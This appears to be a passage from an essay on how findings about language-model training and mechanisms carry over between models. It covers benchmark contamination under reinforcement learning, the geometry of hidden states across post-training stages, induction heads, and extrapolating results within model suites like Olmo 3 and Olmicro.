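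Reinforcement learning makes this harder to detect. In the version used for Olmo 3, the model produces answers, a program checks those with verifiable results, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the base model has already seen the test questions, meaningless rewards can improve its score as much as real ones. The score would then rise during reinforcement learning even though the model had learned the answers earlier. To avoid this, they removed data that overlapped with the test questions and released the RL-Zero models, which are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

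Li and colleagues also compared the stages of post-training, using models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Training on example answers and on human preferences spread the hidden states over more directions, as in the expansion phase of pretraining. Reinforcement learning concentrated them in fewer directions and made the models' answers less varied. These results describe one model's overall geometry, not any particular mechanism, but they suggest that post-training is more than a small final adjustment and that a finding about pretraining needs to be tested again after each later stage. Suites that allow such tests include Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, and Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* also comes with checkpoints from reinforcement learning.

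How far a finding carries over to other models depends on the claim. Induction heads have turned up in so many transformers that I expect a frontier model with ordinary attention layers to have them. I also expect them to do much of its literal copying, although other copying heads may contribute. I am much less confident that they produce most of its in-context learning, because the evidence from large models was correlational and later work on few-shot tasks points to other mechanisms. The point in training when they form carries over least well, because it depends on batch size, sequence length and probably warmup.

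Researchers can test an extrapolation within a suite before relying on it outside the suite. Ai2 fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. Researchers could do the same for a mechanism by measuring its onset and the effect of removing it in the four smaller models, then writing down a prediction for the fifth. This would test the extrapolation over only a doubling in size, from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters, while a trillion-parameter model is about 370 times the size of the largest Olmicro. If the prediction fails for the fifth model, there is no reason to trust the same extrapolation for a trillion-parameter one.
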